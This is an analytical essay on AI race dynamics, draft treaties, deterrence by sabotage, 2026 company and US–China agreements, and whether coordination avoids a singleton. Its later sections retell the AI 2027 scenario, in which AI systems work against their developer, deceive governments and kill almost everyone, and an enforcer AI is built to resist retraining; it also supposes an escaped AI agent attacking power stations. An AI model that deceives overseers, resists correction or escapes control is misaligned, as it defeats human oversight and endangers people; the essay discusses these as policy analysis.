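*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of race an agreement would have to prevent. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

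Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower would do so, because losing is worth nothing to it and overtaking gives it an almost 20% chance of success. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3. The follower could now overtake only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken,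 and the risk of disaster would be 40%.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *µ* = 2. A team can gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions, so capability matters more than recklessness at this value of *µ*.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
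| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity both make a disaster more likely. However, adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. If all the teams merged, the result would be a single project with no rivals, which is close to a singleton.

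### When knowing more is dangerous

The table also shows that the risk rises as teams learn more about capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, whereas a leader that knows only its own high capability feels less pressure to do so. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 1, the risk falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when everyone knows both.

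This is weaker evidence than it seems against the satellites, inspections and disclosures that make other agreements possible, because the model is about knowing who is ahead in a race where nobody has agreed to anything. Verification is about checking whether a rival is keeping a promise. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has trained nothing above a certain size while revealing fairly little about how good its owner's researchers are. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and that teams able to coordinate could agree to take more precautions than they would in a race.

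Complete ignorance is not a realistic option, because AI companies publish their models' test scores and outside organisations rank the models. The practical choice is between the last two columns of the table, where the risks differ by about eight percentage points at most. The order of events still calls for care, because in the model, learning that a rival is close is most dangerous before any limit applies.

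### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written out article by article. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

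The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the drafters' estimate, so nobody could train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models.

Under the proposed agreement, owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, they would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could match that five-year run in 67 days, because it would take only one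 twenty-seventh of the computing.

The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, because the ban on large training runs would not last long without it. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to watch. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed, which makes the research ban much harder to verify than the ban on large training runs.

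To check compliance, the United States and China would each use their own intelligence agencies and receive everything that the treaty's technical staff collected. Either could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, every member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to consent to each inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, a kind of veto that the Iran snapback was designed to avoid.

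A refusal would look suspicious. The draft lets a state act on credible evidence without waiting for a vote. That state should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could hack the offender's AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members promise not to treat such action as aggression, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

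Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but that attack also led to inspectors losing their access. A nuclear power might retaliate against such an attack even if it had promised not to. The threat of attack is more believable against smaller countries, which the treaty would also have to cover. Scher and colleagues think that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both the United States and China paused.

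A member could leave on 12 months' notice, twice as long as the ABM Treaty required. It would have to spend that year giving up or destroying its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and other states could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A state that cooperated would have no head start when it left, but one leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the text.

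They also say that governments are not yet willing to sign, so they sketch a path that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, then adds secure communication channels and annual confidential reports on each country's most powerful systems, and only later sets binding limits. This order is risky in the race model because the reports would reveal what each system could do while both sides were still free to race. Reports on chip locations would reveal less, and inspectors will need that information first anyway.

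### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, doubt that states would keep a promise to stop AI development. They argue that militaries want many of the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They think states already restrain each other without a treaty, because each can wreck the others' AI projects.

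*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would expect either to be dominated by the rival or to be harmed when the rival lost control of the superintelligence. The threatened state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training, launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as normal, and would still not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. If every state expects such attacks, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

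Hendrycks and colleagues call their overall plan the "Multipolar Strategy". Unlike the MIRI treaty, it needs no signatures or joint institutions, and it directly targets any state that tries to become a singleton.

The first difficulty is knowing when to attack. Suppose that a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and that retaliation for a successful attack on the rival's project would do it 20. The state should attack once it thinks the project is more than 20% likely to be a bid for dominance. If an ordinary data centre looks 30% likely to be one, the state will attack it by mistake. An inspection that lowered the estimate to 5% would prevent the attack, so even an innocent owner has a reason to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. They also recommend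 remote sites for data centres and a clear understanding of which steps would lead to which attacks.

Nuclear deterrence is easier to time, because a state with submarines at sea can retaliate after it has been hit. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so, as in arms control, detection and response together must take less time than breakout. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think AI systems doing AI research could compress ten years of progress into one. The faster the last stage goes, the earlier a rival has to attack, and the weaker its evidence will be.

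*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. But they also want AI companies to guard their models against terrorists and disloyal employees, and many of those precautions would make sabotage by a government harder, even if they could not stop it.

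### What the companies have offered

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to help other countries and researchers create the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

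The open letter's signers said that no company could risk dropping out of the race alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

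Support from the companies racing to develop AI is encouraging, since they would bear much of the burden of a slowdown. But signing the letter required little of them. It proposed no limits, inspectors or penalties, and they could keep racing while others built the tools. A company could therefore have signed it whether it wanted a slowdown or only wanted to look responsible.

In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the American lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety urged AI companies to immediately agree with each other on a pace of development. Such a deal would not cover Chinese companies unless they joined, and it might break competition law, since firms that agree to hold back their products usually form a cartel.

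Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), summarised its three steps as outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is riskier for the companies than signing a letter, because evaluators may find something embarrassing. The evaluators would also give rivals some evidence about each other's conduct, although companies that admit them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

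On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

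Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that same month. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting is due by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

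The details were still unsettled when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed in principle to explore incident reporting.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the American broadcaster VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Without a text, nobody can say how much human involvement is enough. An officer who took two seconds to approve each machine-suggested target might satisfy the agreement.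 Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a weapon looks the same whether or not its software waits for human approval.

Neither government has shown much interest in a limit. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that use advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. China speaks more warmly of coordination, and in its account of the meeting it called for joint efforts to manage AI risks and keep the technology under human control. But in its latest five-year plan, the Chinese government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and according to Bessent, China has ordered few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying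 to build its own.

Each side would also care where the limit is set. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, much as a freeze on missiles in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind. The MIRI draft sets its limit well below what the best companies already do, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would give up the American lead. Each country therefore has a reason to reject the version that suits the other, even if both would prefer some limit to none.

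### Measures that inform without binding

War on the Rocks (2026), an American security publication, classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and improve communication between rivals, so that they don't start a war by accident. The agreements are not arms control, because they don't limit what either country can build and include no verification or enforcement.

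The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings with Moscow. In 1987 the two countries added permanent centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, their navies followed common rules for ships and aircraft that came close to each other, without either side having to give up any ships.

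A similar channel could be valuable for AI. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's computers and began attacking American power stations, American officials might take it for an act of war. A quick call from Beijing, with technical details that helped the Americans stop the agent, could prevent a disaster. War on the Rocks also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026.

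A government that had launched the attack deliberately would also call to say it was an accident, and as Fearon showed, a message is hard to believe when a liar could send it just as easily. Instructions for stopping the agent would be more convincing than the call itself, because the Americans could test them.

States agree to confidence-building measures readily, partly because they can easily abandon them. Under the Vienna Document, European countries, the United States and Russia agreed to share information about their armed forces. Russia stopped in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Such a change can itself serve as an early warning, according to War on the Rocks. But these measures mainly help with misunderstandings. They can show a state that its rival is pulling ahead, but they can't stop the rival or make its promises more believable.

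The table compares the proposals with what companies and governments have actually agreed.

| Proposal or agreement | Rule | Who checks | Penalty | How a party can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and limits on research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then sabotage or bombing | 12 months' notice, after giving up its chips |
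| Deterrence under Hendrycks and colleagues | No bid for dominance through AI | Spies, and perhaps inspectors | Sabotage, then bombing | No agreement to leave |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None yet | Tools still to be developed | None | Nothing to leave |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI after Amodei's essay | Let outside evaluators in | The evaluators | None in law | Withdraw the pledge |
| White House accord | Internal controls | External auditor | None in law | Stop taking part |
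| American and Chinese incident channel | Communicate about AI incidents | Nobody | None | Stop using it |

The rows with serious penalties are both proposals on paper. Nobody has yet accepted a penalty for developing AI too fast.

### Tools or willingness

One explanation for this apparent unwillingness is that the tools for checking compliance are missing. The INF Treaty became possible only after negotiators found an inspection that both sides could tolerate, and a leader who would accept a limit on AI may see no point in offering one that nobody can check. On this view, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are right to ask for these tools, and some of the unwillingness will disappear once the tools exist.

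This explanation only partly fits the events of 2026. States could already exchange lists of their data centres and let inspectors count the chips, but neither the United States nor China has offered to. They also haven't published a definition of an AI incident, which requires no technology. Trump has said that he objects to outside control of any kind and that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes this is in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, so proof that his rival had stopped would not give him a reason to stop. Only a credible penalty or a change in how he saw the risks could give him one.

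The main obstacle to a first, simple agreement therefore seems to be a lack of willingness, which can change much faster than technology. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and the hotline followed within a year. A serious AI accident might persuade both governments just as quickly, but the hotline needed only cables and teleprinters, while meters for AI chips still have to be developed. If the governments began that work after an accident in 2028, they would probably not have enough meters in use until 2033 or later. Until then, they would have to rely on inspectors and spies, while better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips a cheat would need to hide.

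This is a good reason to develop the tools before anyone is willing to use them, as the employees' letter proposes. Governments also have reason to settle the easier questions early, such as what counts as an incident and whom to call about one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

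## Does better coordination remove the case for a singleton or postpone it?

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would last only as long as both governments kept to it. Bostrom expects civilisation to form a singleton eventually, so even several decades of successful treaties would not prove him wrong. Good agreements might only postpone the need for a central authority, or they might remove it if the world needs joint rules for just a few dangerous activities. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "singleton", because Bostrom's definition would include a good enough system of agreements.

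### Competition that breaks no promise

Treaties forbid particular acts, but competition can transform the world even if nobody breaks them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers, an outcome that nobody chose for humanity or could have chosen with Stone Age technology.

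Such competition can be decisive even when it is slow. Suppose 1% of the world's wealth belongs to people who reinvest everything and grow 3% richer each year. Everyone else spends some of their wealth on art, leisure and care for the old, and grows 2% richer each year. The first group will own half the world's wealth after about 470 years and 99% after about 940. Neither group has cheated or attacked the other, so an inspector would find no violation.

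Assadi thinks people today may underrate this danger for two reasons. Average wealth is far above subsistence, so societies can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour one set of practices before conditions change again. Both the wealth and the rapid change could end if growth reaches physical limits. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital workers evolve to do better at their jobs and lose the capacity for conscious experience, because it doesn't help them compete.

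Bostrom's worry about a race to colonise space comes from Hanson's (1998) model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, in which colonists settle at a star, build up resources there and launch small craft, or "seeds", towards other stars. Whoever arrives first keeps the star, because claims are hard to enforce against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Suppose one colony builds for 100 years and launches enough seeds for ten to survive. Another launches after 60 years with fewer resources, and only one of its seeds survives. The second colony's descendants don't multiply, but they reach each new star first. Colonists at the front of the wave therefore use every surplus to go faster, until each colony founds only one other on average.

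Hanson's result depends on many generations of settlers. *Space races* points out that his colonists make short hops, and that competition might lead to different strategies if settlers crossed long distances in a few generations. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would probably have to agree on rules before the first ships left, since nobody could catch the ships afterwards. If that agreement required a central authority, the authority would have to be in place by then, which is a very long time away.

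### Losing influence without losing a war

AI could bring a similar problem much sooner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, workers would lose most of that pay. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to those that didn't.

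The loss of influence in one area could then spread to others. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Voters might ask it to protect human jobs, but companies could use their growing wealth to change the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designer intended would not be enough.

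Verification and deposits help here only if governments first promise something, such as to tax AI labour or to reserve certain decisions for people. Each government would then be tempted to relax the rule to attract business. A world authority could remove that temptation by applying the same rule everywhere.

But a world government funded by AI profits would need its citizens as little as a national one would, and they would have nowhere else to go. The argument gives a reason to fear competition but doesn't show that a single authority would be safe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An agreement to slow AI would make that assumption false.

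### When the enforcers fall behind

Agreements among equals work only while the parties remain roughly equal. Suppose five powers each hold 20% of the world's resources and promise to act together against any member that breaks a treaty. A violator then faces rivals with a combined 80%. If one power grows by 5% a year and the others by 2%, it will match all the others combined after about 48 years, and their threat will be much weaker. The rising state's commitment problem therefore applies here too, though it develops over decades.

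Rapid economic growth can shift the balance of power between countries. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that already had 15% to perhaps 95%. The acceleration could also happen in many countries at nearly the same time and leave the balance unchanged.

The five powers could revise the treaty as their strengths changed, but Powell's condition implies that this works only if the change is slow enough. A lasting solution would need an enforcer that no member could outgrow. Assadi notes that global institutions lack this kind of power today. The IAEA can withhold help with civilian nuclear energy from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't use force. If such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, he would call them a world government.

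### Governing only what is dangerous

Countries don't have to agree on taxes or religion to avoid a nuclear war. If only a few activities threaten everyone, the world may need strong rules for those and none for the rest. Assadi lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, and two don't involve a world government. Many actors could coordinate well enough to stop harmful competition, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its competitors.

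The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often manage shared resources without a ruler or private ownership. One of her cases, which Assadi retells, is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

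This is good evidence that coordination doesn't always need a central authority, but Alanya had advantages that great powers lack. Fishers could see when a boat was in the wrong place, and whoever was entitled to that place had an immediate reason to object. A cheater could gain a better catch but not the power to conquer the others. Turkey also had a government that could step in if a quarrel turned violent.

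AI governance already has many overlapping institutions, an arrangement known as polycentric governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the G7's discussions, a United Nations forum that will meet again in May 2027, and a new commission that pairs company chiefs with heads of state. China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*.

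With several institutions, one can act when another fails, but some are rivals. Brookings reports that China wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI. A developer that disliked one institution's rules might move to a country that followed another's. In Alanya, by contrast, all the fishers used the same numbered fishing spots.

### Whether cooperation wins

Cooperation might also help groups compete. In the earlier example, people who spent money on art and leisure grew 2% richer each year and lost ground to those who reinvested everything. If better agreements saved the first group enough on weapons, lawsuits and failed deals to raise its growth to 3.5%, it would pull ahead. More people would also want to join it. Over time, selection could favour honesty and respect for others, because they make cooperation easier.

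This argument is strongest for tools that work only among trustworthy people. But AI negotiators and confidential monitoring would also help cartels, so selection might favour actors who are good at making deals, whatever their aims.

A strong defence would protect groups that lost the competition. Assadi gives the example of the islanders of the Andaman Sea and the Bay of Bengal, some of whom still live as hunter-gatherers because farmers could not reach the most isolated islands until ships improved. He also describes the researcher Carl Shulman's idea that groups could compete as hard as they must until they are safe, and only then start living by their own values. They would have to put off what they want for a very long time without coming to prefer the competition.

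Having many centres of power also limits the damage if one becomes tyrannical. Suppose there are ten powers, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The chance that all ten do is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one does is 89%, so the protection depends on whether the others can resist. If attack is much easier than defence, a single tyranny could conquer the rest, and having more powers could then increase the risk of global tyranny.

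Assadi turns his three conditions into a rough calculation. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each failure a 50% chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. To get the lower limit below 1% with three equal probabilities, one would have to think each condition about 78% likely to hold even if the earlier ones had failed. Few people have good grounds for that much confidence. But an evolutionary future might also turn out well, and Assadi leaves that question open.

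### When a code becomes a ruler

Suppose a group of traders deals fairly only with people who follow its rules. A newcomer loses 3 units by following them and gains up to 10, in proportion to the share of the world that already does so. Once more than 30% of the world has joined, everyone else has a reason to join. Bostrom describes a moral code that could spread this way. If it covered enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the world, he would count it as a singleton even though nobody was in charge.

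Bostrom also says that a singleton would exist if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. Assadi discusses this possibility too, but as something that could make multilateral coordination easier. He therefore sees an alternative to world government in a future that Bostrom would call a singleton.

Bostrom's earliest descriptions were broader still. Bostrom (1998) wrote on a mailing list that a singleton didn't imply "a unity of mind" and had more to do with global efficiency. He thought Hanson's space race was incompatible with a singleton because it would waste resources globally. He also allowed in the same discussion that a singleton's goal could be to let everyone pursue their own aims without coercion, and another member of the list took up the phrase "noncoercive world government".

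If "singleton" is read this broadly, the claim that only a singleton can solve global coordination problems is nearly true by definition, because anything that solved them all would count as one. Ordinary political terms can be just as hard to apply. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, and a similar confederation of the whole world would be equally hard to classify.

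A code and a ruler still differ, whatever we call them. A code may cover only a few activities, and the people who follow it interpret it for themselves and change it when enough of them change their behaviour. A ruler can extend its authority to new activities, has the final say in unclear cases, and can change the rules alone or forbid anyone to change them. People may also be able to leave a code, as a minority of Ethereum's users did when they kept their own record, but leaving would mean little if nobody else would trade with those who left.

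Bostrom worries that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. This worry is strongest when the singleton is a ruler with wide powers and weaker when it is a narrow code with a realistic way out. But a bad code poses a different problem, because there is no one in particular to persuade or remove.

### An AI that enforces a treaty

AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a useful test of these distinctions. OpenBrain, an American company, discovers that its most capable AI system is working against it while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

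In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and replaces the system with safer ones. The American and Chinese AI systems later help their governments reach a treaty, and together they design a new AI called Consensus-1. It must put enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. Countries eventually join a highly federal world government.

In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. The two countries again make peace with the help of their AI systems, but both systems have goals of their own, and the treaty is really a compromise between the two systems. Consensus-1 inherits those goals and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. AI 2027 says that even its slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

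An enforcer like Consensus-1 would solve the commitment problem, because a rising state could not switch it off. It would therefore have to be able to defeat any threat to itself, which is one of the two powers in Bostrom's definition. It might well have the other too. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with three closely matched American companies. In a comment on it, a reader calls Consensus-1 "Earth-ruling" and describes it limiting one AI system to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, with robotic police to enforce property rights.

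The table compares Consensus-1 with a code and a ruler.

| | Self-enforcing code | Ruler | Consensus-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the code covers | Whatever the ruler chooses | What the treaty covers |
| Unclear cases | Members decide | The ruler decides | The AI decides |
| Changing the rules | Enough members act differently | The ruler agrees | Nobody can override its duty to enforce the treaty |
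| Leaving | Possible but costly | Only if the ruler allows it | Only if the treaty allows it |

Consensus-1 has narrower duties than a ruler, but it is just as hard to resist. Two independent powers create this singleton by agreement, so the most effective coordination technology in the story produces a singleton rather than replacing one.

Whether that is good depends on who designs it. Assadi discusses a similar proposal by Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. He doubts that rivals could trust such a project, and cites a 2015 programming contest as a warning. Contestants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament inspection. The software would check whether an object was a real warhead and answer only yes or no, and it had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program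 could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

AI systems might check each other's work better than people can. But Assadi notes that if they resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their workings no better than we understand human brains. In AI 2027, the governments would also have to rely on AI systems to judge whether Consensus-1 was safe, and in the racing ending those systems deceive the governments.

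### Terms that nobody can change

An enforcer that nobody can retrain also preserves its makers' mistakes. In the past, bad arrangements often ended because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Assadi explains why advanced AI might remove this safeguard. AI systems don't have to age, they can use error correction to preserve complicated instructions exactly, and if their goals drift, it may be possible to reset them to an earlier version. When values or rules become permanent in this way, it is called lock-in.

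If the European powers at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 had built a permanent enforcer for their settlement, they might have prevented the First World War. They would also have kept several emperors in power over peoples who had no say, with no prospect of reform unless the emperors had written it into the terms.

Rules that are easy to change avoid this danger but bring back the commitment problem, because a state that grows stronger can demand better terms. A compromise is to make the parties renew the agreement periodically. If they renew it every 30 years, with a 90% chance of success each time, it has about a 35% chance of lasting 300 years. The parties could also make only the most important rule permanent, such as a ban on attacking one another, and leave the division of resources open to revision, though this would still favour whoever was ahead when the ban took effect.

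The terms may be better if many powers negotiate them. Suppose any given power has a 10% chance of caring greatly about some worthwhile goal, such as animal welfare. Among ten powers, the chance that at least one does is 65%. That power could trade something it values less for protection for animals everywhere. Forethought favours spreading power widely partly because this creates more opportunities for such trades.

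Adding powers helps only if they can still reach an agreement. With 50 powers, the chance that at least one speaks for animals rises above 99%, but more governments can also hold out for a better deal.

### A bad singleton or a risky peace

A singleton risks going bad permanently, while a multipolar world faces some risk of collapse every year. To compare these risks using invented numbers, suppose a singleton has a 20% chance of going permanently bad soon after its creation and is otherwise safe. Suppose also that a multipolar world has a 0.5% chance of collapse this year. The table shows the chance that each arrangement has avoided disaster.

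| Arrangement | After 45 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton, 20% chance of going bad | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Multipolar, 0.5% a year forever | 80% | 61% | 0% |
| Multipolar, 0.5% a year, halving every 25 years | 84% | 79% | 78% |
| Multipolar, 0.5% a year, halving every 10 years | 91% | 90% | 90% |

If the yearly risk stays the same, the singleton and the multipolar world are about equally safe over 45 years, and the singleton is safer over any longer period. If the risk halves every decade, the multipolar world is safer however long it lasts, and this remains true as long as the risk halves faster than about every 22 years. Coordination therefore has to keep improving, because an arrangement with the same small risk every year will eventually fail.

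Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Better verification and defence would lower the yearly risk, but Bostrom's urn may contain inventions that raise it. Even states at peace with one another could still face dangerous small actors.

The comparison also treats collapse and a bad singleton as equally bad. People might recover from a collapse, whereas a bad singleton could last indefinitely, which favours the multipolar world. But a multipolar world could avoid collapse every year and still drift into a future that nobody wanted. A 12% chance of that would cancel the advantage in the last row.

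A good singleton might not be permanently safe either. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) argues that no agency can prevent every threat to itself, since none is likely to survive the end of the universe. This hardly affects the choice, because a multipolar world wouldn't survive it either. A more practical concern is that a world government might break up. Assadi points out that even one lasting a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

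### What delay can buy

A singleton may be impossible to undo, but a multipolar world can still create one later. So even someone who expects the world to need a singleton has a reason to wait, if waiting makes the singleton less likely to go bad.

Suppose that research would reduce the singleton's chance of going bad from 20% to 10%. If the yearly risk of collapse is 0.5%, that improvement is worth waiting up to about 23 years for, but if the risk is 2%, the limit is less than six years. Agreements that lower the yearly risk make waiting safer, so they can be valuable even if they only postpone a singleton.

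Waiting can also mean missing a good opportunity. Two equally strong powers might accept fair terms for a joint authority today, but if one pulled ahead over the next 20 years, it might refuse them. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how they would found such an authority and what it would never be allowed to do, though a much stronger power might ignore that agreement.

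Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a delay of this kind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, under which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and safely. Progress that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the accompanying scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, after years spent making AI safe, spreading power widely and keeping decisions reversible.

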